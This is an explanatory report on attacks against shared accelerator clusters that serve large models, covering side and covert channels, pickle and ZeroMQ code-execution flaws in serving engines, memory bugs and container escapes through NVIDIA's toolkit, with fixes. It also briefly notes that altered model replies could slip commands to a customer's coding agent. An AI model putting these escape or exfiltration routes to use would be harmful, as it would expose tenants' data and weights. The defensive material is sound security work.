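# Attacks on shared GPU and TPU clusters that run large models: code execution, data leakage and defences

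## What do the customers of an accelerator cluster share, and who might attack it?

Large language models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of machine learning. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and NVIDIA makes most of those in data centres. Google builds and rents out an alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU). One chip is rarely enough for a large model, so operators join many into a cluster of servers, or hosts, linked by fast networks. Each host has ordinary processors (CPUs) and several accelerators.

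Most users of a shared accelerator cluster rent it. A tenant is a customer whose workload runs on a provider's shared machines, and tenants may have tenants of their own. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that rent GPUs from "neoclouds", firms whose main business is GPU rental. Some neoclouds also run models on the machines they rent out and sell the models' answers. On one platform that Nanos and colleagues tested, a neighbouring tenant was a company that served open models to the public. That company's users had probably never heard of the platform's provider, but they depended on it to keep tenants isolated from one another.

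### The path of one request

When a customer types a question into a chat service, the message crosses the internet encrypted and arrives on the data centre's frontend network, which connects the servers to the outside. A separate backend network connects the servers to one another. Tenants normally share the cables and switches of both networks, and the provider configures which machines can reach which others.

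The message then reaches a gateway, software that decrypts it, checks the customer's access key, records usage for billing and forwards the text to an available copy of the model. Every customer's messages pass through the gateway, so its logs and key store hold data from all of them.

The serving engine comes next. This is software, such as vLLM or SGLang, that loads a model and answers requests with it. The engine cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and packs several customers' requests into one batch, because a GPU works more efficiently on many at once. According to *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the CPU schedules the work and rarely needs to read the content, while the GPU does the computing and holds most of the private data. Much of that data sits in the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed so that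 the GPU doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Customers in a batch share the engine, the model's weights and the GPU's memory.

The engine usually runs in a container, a packaged workload that shares the host's operating system kernel and GPU driver with other containers on that host. The driver is privileged software on the host that controls the GPU and keeps its users apart. The engine calls it to allocate GPU memory and submit GPU programs, the code that runs on the GPU itself. The container may in turn run in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. Virtual machines on the same host share a hypervisor, the software that divides the physical machine among them.

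On the GPU, these programs read the weights and the KV cache and produce one token. If the model spans several GPUs, the GPUs exchange partial results. The token then goes back to the host's memory, the engine turns it into text, and the gateway sends it to the customer. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

Tenants also share several systems outside this path: the storage that holds the weights, the monitoring that collects logs, the management network through which staff restart machines, and the control plane, which assigns workloads to hosts (often using Kubernetes). Nanos and colleagues examined 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026 and found information about other tenants exposed through each of these systems. At one provider, the monitoring dashboard showed each tenant only its own figures, but the credential the dashboard used could fetch the logs of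 every tenant on the platform, including banks and a national intelligence agency.

### Inside the GPU

Each of a GPU's processing units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, has a small cache for recently used data. The units share a larger L2 cache and, behind it, the main memory. Workstation cards commonly use GDDR6 as main memory, and data-centre GPUs use HBM, which consists of stacks of memory placed next to the processor. Both types store bits as electric charge, and a disturbance can flip a bit.

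Error-correcting code (ECC) adds bits that let the memory repair or detect such flips. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and capacity by 6% on GDDR cards, and that two cloud providers rented out GDDR6 GPUs with ECC off by default. The setting matters for security because an attacker can sometimes flip bits on purpose.

Each process on a GPU uses its own set of addresses, which the GPU translates into physical memory locations using a page table. The driver writes separate page tables for each process, so a program ordinarily has no address that leads to another process's data. But NVIDIA GPUs keep the page tables in the same memory as the data they protect, so anyone who can rewrite the tables can read the rest of the card's memory.

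A GPU can also read and write the host's memory without the CPU copying each byte, a technique called direct memory access. A compromised GPU could use this to read or change data throughout the host's memory, so servers have an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts a device can access. The IOMMU has to leave open the areas through which the GPU and its driver exchange messages, so the boundary between GPU and host also depends on how carefully the driver handles those messages.

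GPUs exchange data over direct links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. In larger systems, these links run through switch chips that many GPUs share.

### Where the boundary lies in each way of sharing

Customers of a public API that serves one model share the most. Their data sits together in the memory of one engine, so the driver and page tables, which separate processes, do not separate these customers. Only the engine's own records show which part of the KV cache belongs to which customer. The software that keeps these records is large and changes often. Shi and colleagues count 146,000 lines of code in vLLM, 244 imported libraries and about 7,500 changes in a year. However, these customers can submit only requests, not their own programs.

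In the other arrangements, tenants run their own GPU programs. When several processes share one NVIDIA GPU, the default is time-slicing, in which the chip runs one process's programs for a moment, then switches to the next. *Berth* (2026) measured turns of about 2 milliseconds under the default setting. Page tables keep the processes' memory separate, and a process's data can stay on the card while others run. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, a guide to its container service, describes this as software-level isolation and warns that nothing limits how much memory one workload takes.

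NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs from several processes run on a GPU simultaneously instead of taking turns. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, each process keeps its own address space, but a fatal fault in one also ends the others' work on that GPU. The processes share caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware. NVIDIA built MPS for cooperating processes. By default, different users must wait for one another, but a special mode lets them run together "while dropping isolation between users". *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) calls MPS unsuitable for multi-user sharing because a fault in one process can affect the others. Google Cloud still offers MPS for sharing a GPU between containers, but advises that workloads must tolerate its limited memory protection and error containment.

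Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) enforces the boundary in hardware by dividing one GPU into as many as seven instances. According to NVIDIA's documentation, an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory has eight memory slices of 5 gigabytes each and seven slices of processing units, which an administrator combines into instances of different sizes. Each instance has its own path through the memory system, with its own share of the L2 cache and its own memory controllers, and a fault in one instance leaves the others running.

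The instances are not completely separate, however. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) cites a finding that they all share one last-level cache for address translations. Tenants who use their instances through containers also share the host's driver, as *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) notes for NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU.

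With a virtual GPU, each tenant gets a virtual machine and runs a separate driver inside it. An older NVIDIA brief describes virtual GPUs that run on the chip in turn, while the IOMMU protects each virtual machine's memory. Providers can also place virtual GPUs on MIG instances, which gives tenants separate slices of hardware as well as separate operating systems.

A provider may instead give a whole GPU to one virtual machine on a host that several tenants use. The tenants then don't share the GPU's caches or memory, but they still share the hypervisor, the CPUs and possibly the switches between GPUs. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)*, documentation for a cloud-management product, describes one way to protect the switches, in which a separate service machine controls them and customers' virtual machines cannot see them. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes a stricter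 option for larger systems, in which each link belongs to one tenant, though NVIDIA says many environments don't need it.

Tenants who rent whole hosts, known as bare metal, don't share the machine with other customers and usually have full administrator rights over it. They still share the data centre's networks, storage and control plane. On InfiniBand, a common type of backend network, NVIDIA separates tenants with partition keys, which control which machines can see each other. Nanos and colleagues tested a cluster where the provider had left the default partition active, and they could see 532 host names and endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers.

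Bare-metal tenants also share hardware over time. Many hosts contain a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. Reinstalling the host does not clean the card, so a tenant's changes to it can remain after their rental ends if the provider lets tenants access the card and does not reset it between rentals.

### How common each arrangement is

There appears to be no public count of tenants or GPUs by type of sharing. The broadest evidence comes from Cast AI's *Kubernetes Optimization Report*, which covers tens of thousands of clusters at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with GPU data up to April 2026. GPUs there were busy 5% of the time on average, and the report calls GPU sharing "nearly absent in practice". It gives no percentage for sharing, and Cast AI sells software to reduce this waste. It also measured organisations before they switched on its automation, and these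 may well be more wasteful than most. It is still plausible that sharing is rare, because a company selling GPU sharing has little reason to understate the room for it and no reason to hide existing customers' success with it.

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) notes that many batch clusters give each job exclusive use of its GPUs, even though more than 70% of the jobs it measured used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory. Nanos and colleagues report that most of the GPU clouds give customers dedicated hosts and that the leading AI laboratories use bare-metal servers. *Flex-MIG* (2025), a study of clusters that partition GPUs with MIG, covers only small and medium models because large language models already fill a GPU or need several.

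Idle chips are expensive, so cloud providers are under pressure to share them. In July 2025 Amazon Web Services began renting fractions of a GPU for the first time, down to an eighth of a chip with 3 gigabytes of memory (*Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs*, 2025). It marketed them mainly for graphics work. Someone who uses a large language model today is more likely to share a serving engine and the data centre's network with strangers than a GPU divided this way.

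### Four attackers and what they want

The weakest attacker can only send requests, which requires just an account, sometimes a free one. This attacker chooses what text to send and when, and can measure how long each answer takes.

Another attacker supplies a model file or container image and waits for someone to load it. The attacker can share it through a public repository, without an account with the victim's provider. Some model files can contain code, and container software may process parts of an image with the host's privileges before the container starts.

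An attacker can rent capacity on the same hardware as a victim and run programs there. *GPUBreach* and *PAGE404* both assume an attacker in this position who has no administrator rights. Getting placed alongside the right victim is difficult, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that earlier research has demonstrated practical techniques for doing so in clouds.

Whoever administers the host, whether an employee or an intruder with an employee's password, can normally read everything on it. Shi and colleagues give the example of an administrator at an outsourced model service who collects users' data for training. Containers and virtual machines don't protect against this, since the administrator controls them. Trusted execution environments are designed to prevent the administrator from reading their memory. The leading laboratories also limit access by contract. According to Nanos and colleagues,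 they generally allow the neocloud's staff only read access to the systems the laboratories rent.

These positions overlap. A request that triggers a flaw in the serving engine can let its sender run programs. On bare metal, the tenant is the host's administrator, which undermines designs that trust the administrator. Nanos and colleagues found this problem in NVIDIA's programmable network cards, whose default mode trusts the tenant that a GPU cloud needs to confine.

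Model weights are the most obvious target, because they are expensive to train and anyone who copies them can run the model. Lin and colleagues extracted a language model's weights from GPU memory in their laboratory. Prompts and answers may contain medical questions or company documents. Credentials, such as access keys in a host's memory, are useful mostly for getting into other systems. A thief with no interest in the victim's data can still steal computing time and resell it.

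Disruption ranges from a crash to wrong answers with no obvious sign of failure. Lin and colleagues reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by altering a single branch in a library's code in GPU memory. Altered answers can do more harm when software acts on them. Nanos and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls a model service's replies could insert a command for a customer's coding agent, which might run it on the customer's computer.

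### Inferring data and running code

Some attackers learn about a victim's data without reading the victim's memory. They use a side channel, which is an unintended signal, such as a delay, that reveals another party's data or activity. A common example on GPUs is a tenant who repeatedly times a small task of their own. The task slows down when a neighbour is busy, so the pattern of delays reveals when the neighbour is working and something about the work. From one MIG instance, Nazaraliyev and colleagues estimated the length of prompts that a model was processing in another, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but they did not recover any of the words.

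A covert channel is a hidden route by which two cooperating programs pass data across a boundary meant to separate them, so an attacker needs a program already running inside the victim's workload. That program sends bits by alternately putting a heavy load on a shared component and leaving it idle. Its partner in another tenancy measures the component's speed and reads slow as one and fast as zero. *PAGE404* reached about 8,500 bits per second between MIG instances. At that speed, a 256-bit encryption key would cross in a few hundredths of a second, but 100 gigabytes of model weights would take about three years.

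Remote code execution, by contrast, lets an attacker run code of their choice on a machine they reach over a network. The attacker can then do whatever the compromised program could do and no longer has to infer anything. Shi and colleagues tried this on an older version of vLLM, using a flaw that later versions fix. Once inside the engine, they changed its bookkeeping so that every answer drew on the first customer's KV cache, while the GPU ran only its usual programs. Two test users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their own name, and both got a reply addressed to Alice.

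## How can an outsider run code on a model server?

To run code on a model server, an outsider has to get the serving engine to treat untrusted data as instructions. Four weaknesses have repeatedly made this possible. Some engines leave internal network ports open to any sender. Some unpack messages with pickle, a data format that can run code while a program loads it. Model files can contain programs as well as weights. Errors in memory handling can let a crafted message overwrite data that the engine relies on.

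### Internal ports that accept any sender

An engine is usually several programs. One receives requests, another schedules them, and others, called workers, run the model, often on more than one host. They exchange messages while producing each answer. Many engines send these messages with ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library that can open a network port in a few lines of code. Unless a developer turns on its security features, ZeroMQ neither encrypts messages nor checks who sent them.

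Developers accepted that because they expected only the engine's own programs to connect. An open port lets a stranger send messages to the engine, but whether those messages can run code depends on how the engine unpacks them.

### Data that runs code when a program loads it

A program holds its data in memory as objects, such as a list of waiting requests. To send an object to another machine, the program serializes it (turns it into a string of bytes), and the receiver deserializes the bytes to rebuild the object. Some formats, such as JSON, can represent only plain values like text, numbers and lists.

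A file in Python's pickle format is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of those instructions can be to call a function. This lets pickle handle almost any Python object, which is why developers like it, but it also lets whoever wrote the pickle choose which function the receiver calls. Python's documentation warns programmers never to unpickle data they don't trust.

Checking an object after unpickling it doesn't help, because any code in the pickled data has already run. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, the open-source serving engine LMDeploy unpickled each message from a peer machine and only then tested whether the result was the expected type of object. The flaw (CVE-2026-76850, severity 9.3) affects versions from 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0.

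### ShadowMQ

*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) explains why several engines combined an open ZeroMQ port with pickle. In 2024, Lumelsky's team at the security company Oligo found this combination in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for applications that use its Llama models. Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October. The team then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server.

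Developers had copied the vulnerable code from one engine to another. The affected file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Lumelsky named the pattern ShadowMQ. He attributes it to developers competing on speed, borrowing components from one another, and getting little warning from the documentation about a convenient function that receives and unpickles a message in one step, rather than to carelessness.

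Oligo sells software that detects this pattern, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But Meta, NVIDIA, Modular and vLLM's maintainers all changed their code in response. NVIDIA kept pickle and made TensorRT-LLM verify a signature on each message. vLLM made a newer engine the default, which BeyondMachines describes as an incomplete fix, presumably because the older engine kept the flaw. In November 2025, Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable, and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

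Severity scores for these flaws vary widely, depending largely on whether the scorer assumes that an attacker can reach the port. The Hacker News (2025) reports two scores for the original Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. For the TensorRT-LLM flaw, BeyondMachines lists 8.8, while Lumelsky cites 9.3 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. A score near 10 usually applies to a badly configured server, and the same flaw may pose almost no risk on a single closed machine.

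Similar flaws kept appearing after the earlier ones were publicised. Orca Security audited SGLang and reported three more unsafe deserialization flaws in 2026. Two of them allow code execution without a login if the operator exposes certain features to the network. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, describes a flaw of the same class found in April 2026 in KTransformers, another engine, and gives it a severity of 9.3. Another appeared in July in an optional backup feature of SGLang, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) scores it at 9.1.

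### How an internal port becomes reachable

Software designed for trusted clients can end up exposed to outsiders. One example is LMCache, an open-source program that stores KV caches so that engines such as vLLM can reuse them. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server that the engine's workers contact through ZeroMQ. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed that anyone who could reach this server could run code on it with a single message (CVE-2026-105192, severity 9.8).

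By default, the LMCache server listens only to programs on its own machine. To share a cache among several machines, operators have to give the server an address that the other machines can reach. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), LMCache's example configuration for Kubernetes made the server listen on every network interface, so an operator who copied it would have opened the port without deciding to. LMCache running inside a single vLLM process opens no port.

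The flaw affects versions 0.3.9, released in October 2025, to 0.5.5, as well as the release candidates for 0.5.6. No fix existed on the day of disclosure, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), which carries advisory data from 16 October, lists the final version 0.5.6 as fixed. This version replaces pickle with MessagePack, a compact format, and accepts only a fixed list of data types. The developers also made the example configurations accept only local connections and stopped running the official containers as root, the account with full administrator rights.

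The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user opened six other reports about LMCache. The user alleges that people can access different tenants' cached data without logging in, and that network services execute commands. LMCache's maintainers had not confirmed any of the six reports when JFrog's disclosure made the news.

A port can be open to outsiders even when the operator has configured the server correctly. One part of vLLM used a component of PyTorch, the library on which most engines are built, to help machines find each other. The operator could give this component a private address, and vLLM's documentation advised keeping it on a secured network. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* explains that PyTorch listened on all interfaces regardless of that address, which it used only when connecting to other machines. Since vLLM also unpickled the data it received, an outsider could run code.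 PyTorch's developers considered the behaviour intentional, so vLLM's developers wrote a workaround that makes the component listen only on the private address.

An attacker could get into LMDeploy without reaching its internal port. A request to the engine's web interface could specify which machine the engine should connect to, so an attacker could name their own machine, wait for the engine to connect, and reply with the malicious message. A firewall that blocks incoming connections to internal ports does not stop this.

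If the provider does not properly separate tenants' networks, other customers may be able to reach a port even when it is not exposed to the internet. Nanos and colleagues found clusters with this flaw. An intruder who has broken into any machine on the internal network may also be able to reach the port.

Lumelsky's team searched the internet for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends when a program connects, and found thousands of exposed ports. Some clearly belonged to working model servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so there are certainly fewer vulnerable engines than exposed ports, perhaps far fewer.

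The table lists pickle flaws for which developers have released at least a partial remedy.

| Software | Date | Severity | Remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack, CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | 6.3 or 9.3 | JSON replaces pickle | Lumelsky |
| vLLM's older engine, CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | 8.0 | Newer engine by default (partial) | BeyondMachines |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | 8.8 or 9.3 | Signed messages, from version 0.18.2 | BeyondMachines |
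| Modular Max Server, CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | No score | MessagePack replaces pickle | Lumelsky |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-76850 | 2026 | 9.3 | JSON replaces pickle, from version 0.16.0 | VulnCheck |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | October 2026 | 9.8 | MessagePack replaces pickle, from version 0.5.6 | OffSeq |

### Model files and repositories that carry code

An attacker who cannot reach any of the server's ports can still publish a malicious model and wait for someone to load it. PyTorch's traditional file format stores weights as a pickle, so loading an untrusted model file can run an attacker's code, just as unpickling an untrusted message can. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that accepts only a short list of harmless types. This loader was already available as an option, but in versions up to 2.5.1 a crafted file could bypass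 the restriction and run code (CVE-2025-32434).

Model repositories can also contain Python files. A new kind of model may need code that the standard libraries lack, so its publisher includes that code with the weights. The loading library runs it if the user agrees. Users who agree once may later receive different code, because the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's account, can change the repository. Users can prevent this by specifying the exact version to download.

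The libraries that load models can also have flaws. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, June 2026) reported that a malicious model could run code through a flaw at Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public repository of models. Such attacks need a victim to load the model, so they are slower and less certain than sending a message to an open port. But a service that lets customers upload and run their own models routinely loads strangers' files.

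### Memory errors

A file or message that contains no code can still cause code to run if the program reading it has a bug. Engines contain parts written in C and C++, which let a program write to any address in its memory. The programmer has to check that each write stays inside the area set aside for it. If a check is missing, an attacker may be able to overwrite something outside that area, such as the address of the next function the program will call.

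The open-source engine llama.cpp, popular for running models on private servers and personal computers, has had this problem several times in its optional RPC server, which spreads a model across several machines and has no authentication. On 26 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed that the server skipped a bounds check in a special case, so anyone who could reach it could crash it or run code (CVE-2026-137567). *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) gives the severity as 9.8, while *CVE-2026-137567* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) lists 9.3 under a newer version of the scoring system. Builds b11450 to b12657 are vulnerable. The fixed build, b12658, came out two days before the disclosure, and nobody had reported an attack by 27 November.

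The score overstates the flaw's danger to the average user, since someone who runs llama.cpp on one machine and has never started the RPC server is not affected. The project's documentation already called the component "fragile and insecure" and warned against running it on an open network. Still, the component has a poor record. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024) describes an earlier memory flaw in it, also scored 9.8. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes another, fixed in build b8492, in which the server again skipped its checks in a special case. According to Faisal, the November flaw was the third critical one in the component in about five weeks. Developers have evidently been repairing individual checks in a design that relies on senders being trustworthy.

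Other memory errors lie in code that handles ordinary requests or model files. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) records a memory error from January 2026 in llama.cpp's main server that involves a value in a customer's request and has a severity of 8.8. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported that researchers presented ten memory-safety flaws in llama.cpp at the security conference DEF CON in August 2026.

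Three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server together let an attacker go from sending ordinary requests to running code, without access to any internal port. Triton can run models through a Python component, which exchanges data with the main server through a shared memory region. In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed that an oversized request produced an error message containing the region's private name. Triton also had a public feature that let customers share memory with the server to speed up large transfers, and it did not check whether the name a customer supplied was that of an internal region. An attacker could supply the leaked name, then read and alter the server's internal messages until it ran their code. NVIDIA gave the flaws (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) severity scores of 8.1, 7.5 and 5.9 and fixed them in version 25.07. None was rated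 critical, so an operator who patched only critical flaws would have left all three in place.

The engine and the tools around it parse the hosted model's output, which a customer's prompt may have shaped, so that output is also untrusted input.

### What the attacker holds afterwards

An intruder who breaks into a serving engine can read the model's weights and the prompts and answers of every customer whose requests the engine handles. The engine's process often also has credentials, such as those for downloading models from the company's cloud storage. Compromising a gateway can be worse, because it holds keys for several model services.

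The official LMCache containers ran the program as root, so an attacker who exploited the flaw could control the container but would still have to escape it to control the host. Because of this root access, OffSeq's automated analysis warns of "full system compromise", which slightly overstates the risk.

Access to one machine often leads to others, because the cluster's internal ports accept whatever comes from inside the network. In vLLM's version of ShadowMQ, which affected deployments with several hosts, the secondary hosts unpickled what the primary host sent them, so an attacker who took over the primary could take over the rest. Lumelsky adds that an intruder may ignore the data and use the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, as happened in a campaign against Ray, a program that distributes work across clusters.

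### How many flaws remain

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, made the first systematic study of bugs in this software. They collected 2,488 closed bug reports from the public repositories of llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM, as of 1 December 2024. They then randomly sampled reports for each engine and removed those that did not describe real bugs, which left 929.

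Two of the researchers sorted half of the bugs together to develop categories, then sorted the other half separately to test them. Their agreement was 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for causes, where 1 is perfect. The final categories were six symptoms and 28 root causes. More than 35% of the bugs did not crash the engine but caused problems such as wrong output or slow responses, so an operator who watches only for crashes would miss them.

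Liu and colleagues also found that the pattern of bug symptoms and causes was similar across engines, with correlations above 0.5. This fits Lumelsky's account of copied code, though engines that do the same job would probably share some kinds of bugs even without copying. The study covers bugs of every kind and does not estimate how many an attacker could exploit.

In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws with a fuzzer called GRIEF. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs and checks for failures. Most fuzzers vary the content of a single input, but GRIEF varies whole sequences of requests, including when each arrives, which ones overlap and which the customer cancels halfway. It measures delays, memory use and KV cache activity, and uses the results to choose the next sequence.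 When something looks wrong, GRIEF replays the sequence under controlled conditions, because a busy engine can slow down or choose a different word even when there is no flaw.

The team tested vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each with a small model of half a billion parameters. They report 15 vulnerabilities. The engines' developers have confirmed ten, and two have CVE numbers. The paper's breakdown by type covers 13: seven in which the engine mixed up or corrupted stored state, four in which one customer's requests slowed or stalled others, and two that crashed the server. In one case, a customer's valid requests made other customers wait 1,361 times as long for the first token, and then stopped their answers.

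None of these types involves running code. GRIEF sends only valid requests, so it is unlikely to find pickle flaws on internal ports or memory errors that need malformed data. Its results suggest that the engines had received little testing of this kind, since a short search with a small model found so much.

### AI systems that find flaws

Reading a large codebase for mistakes used to take an expert weeks, which limited how many flaws anyone found. AI models have greatly reduced this work. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, for features that pass user input to something that executes code. This led them to one flaw that let outsiders open a session with a made-up access token (CVE-2026-59822) and another that let a logged-in user run code as root (CVE-2026-59821).

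The login requirement does not keep outsiders out of every gateway. The researchers scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, and 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no authentication.

Maintainers of software other than serving engines report large numbers of such findings. In *Keeping up with AI*, Valkey developers Olson, Murphy and Patro (2026) count five security advisories in the open-source data store's first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026, nearly four times the monthly rate. They attribute the rise to AI models that search code cheaply, but their count doesn't separate the flaws that AI found from the rest, so it can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

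In their account, three researchers independently reported the same bug in a rarely used feature within two weeks. An attacker could find such a flaw just as quickly and not report it, so developers can no longer assume that a flaw will stay hidden while they prepare a fix.

AI may also help to spread the mistakes it finds. Lumelsky notes that code-writing tools tend to repeat common examples, including vulnerable ones.

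### Fixes for this layer

The most reliable way to prevent pickle attacks is to stop using pickle. JSON and MessagePack messages decoded as plain values can't instruct the receiver to call a function, so a malicious message can at worst contain wrong values, which the program can reject. The equivalent for weights is safetensors, a file format that stores only numbers with their names and shapes, and no executable code. It doesn't remove the need for careful parsing, as the memory errors in llama.cpp show, and it doesn't protect a user who agrees to run the Python files in a repository.

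Authentication is the other main fix. In TensorRT-LLM, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the receiver checks the code before it unpickles anything. This keeps strangers out, but an attacker who has taken over one machine in the group can probably read the key there and sign messages to the others. Authentication alone would not have protected LMDeploy because, as HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* explains, the engine would have authenticated itself to whatever machine the attacker's request named. Servers that use safe formats also need authentication, because a stranger who cannot run code may still be able to read a cache or issue commands.

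Internal ports should listen only on the local machine or, if several machines must work together, on a private network that no other tenant can reach. A firewall helps, but JFrog points out that any host still able to connect to a vulnerable LMCache server can run code on it. Operators should also check which addresses a running engine listens on, since the PyTorch case shows that these can differ from the addresses in the configuration file. Running the engine without root rights limits what an intruder can do.

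To patch LMCache, operators probably have to upgrade all the machines that share a cache together, because version 0.5.6 changed the format of its messages as well as the code that reads them. JFrog's advisory includes no method for checking whether someone used the flaw before the upgrade.

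## How can a customer's workload break out of its container or virtual machine?

An attacker who takes over a serving engine usually ends up inside a container, and a tenant who rents GPU time often starts in one. To reach other tenants' data on the same machine, either must get from the container to the host.

The host's kernel confines a container by letting its processes see only their own files, programs and network connections, and by limiting how much memory and processor time they use. An attacker can escape by exploiting a flaw in the kernel, which all the containers share, or by making a privileged program on the host act outside those limits. Supporting GPUs adds code to the kernel and privileged programs to the host, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

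### What a GPU adds to a container

A container cannot normally use the host's GPU. It needs NVIDIA libraries compatible with the host's driver and permission to access the device. The open-source NVIDIA Container Toolkit sets up both each time a container starts. Many AI platforms and ready-made machine images include the toolkit, and NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs it automatically on Kubernetes clusters.

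The toolkit must run on the host with administrator rights, because a container cannot give itself access to a device. Wiz explains that it also runs before the container's restrictions are all in force. It then handles files from the container's image, which an attacker may have built. A mistake at this stage can let the attacker escape before the container's own program has started.

The GPU driver is exposed for as long as the container runs, because the container's programs keep calling it. Much of the driver runs inside the host's kernel with the kernel's full rights. Only containers with a GPU can call this code. An attacker in one can send the driver malformed requests, and a memory error in the driver could give them control of the kernel and so of every container on the host.

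Wiz's researchers noticed that AI providers ran different customers' containers on the same GPU, and set out to study whether one customer could reach another's models or prompts through it. According to Wiz, they then looked at the Container Toolkit and saw so many possible ways out of a container that they put the GPU work aside.

### A path that changed after the check

The first flaw found, CVE-2024-0132, was in a backward-compatibility feature of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. A container image can include its own versions of some NVIDIA libraries, and the toolkit made these appear in the folder where the container's programs look for libraries. It first listed the files and followed any links (entries that point to another location) to find where each path led. It then attached the files one at a time.

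The toolkit assumed that nothing would change between checking a path and using it, but attaching one file could change where the next path led. An attacker could build an image in which a path stayed inside the container when checked but led to the host's files when used. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Wiz demonstrated a complete takeover of a host. The flaw let the container read all of the host's files but not change them. However, Linux lets a program send messages through a socket, a file-system entry that programs use to communicate, even where the program can't alter files. Wiz used the socket of Docker, the software managing the containers, to start a second container with full rights over the host.

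The flaw also affected containers running under gVisor, a Google sandbox that handles many of a container's kernel calls itself to keep the container away from the host's kernel. gVisor didn't prevent the attack because the toolkit's error occurred on the host. The takeover through Docker's socket needed adjustments on some Linux systems with gVisor.

Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), an advisory from the European Union's computer security team, rates the flaw's severity at 9.0. The flaw did not affect containers that receive their GPU through the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer standard for describing devices to containers, because CDI bypasses the faulty code.

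### A repair that left a way through

NVIDIA's security team then found that the fix in version 1.16.2 was incomplete, so operators who had upgraded to it were still exposed. NVIDIA tracked the remaining vulnerability as CVE-2025-23359 and fixed it in version 1.17.4. Wiz withheld the technical details of the original flaw until then because they would have helped attackers find the bypass.

The takeover that Wiz published uses the original flaw. Wiz does not describe a separate demonstration of the bypass, though the bypass would presumably allow the same takeover. Wiz advises operators to install version 1.17.4 of the toolkit and not to turn off the option that stops it from using libraries supplied by the container.

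### A setting that the container supplied

An attacker could exploit the third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, without carefully arranging files. The toolkit does part of its setup through hooks, small programs that the container software runs at fixed points while it creates a container. One hook ran on the host with administrator rights and handled library compatibility, the same job that had caused the earlier trouble.

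Linux programs receive settings called environment variables when they start, and a container image can define these variables for the programs inside the container. Hooks of this type also inherit the image's variables unless a developer prevents it, which NVIDIA's developers had not done. One standard variable makes a program load an extra code library at startup. Because the hook was working in the container's own folder, an attacker could put a library in the image and have the hook load it with the host's highest privileges.

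Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* shows how to escape a container with three lines of build instructions and one small library. The test image ran a harmless command on the host as root. Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest whose organisers pass findings to manufacturers, and NVIDIA published its fix on 15 July.

CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), which reproduces NVIDIA's bulletin, gives the severity as 9.0. Some of the affected versions use CDI, so operators whom CDI had protected from the first flaw could not assume it protected them from this one. Operators who couldn't upgrade at once could turn off the compatibility hook.

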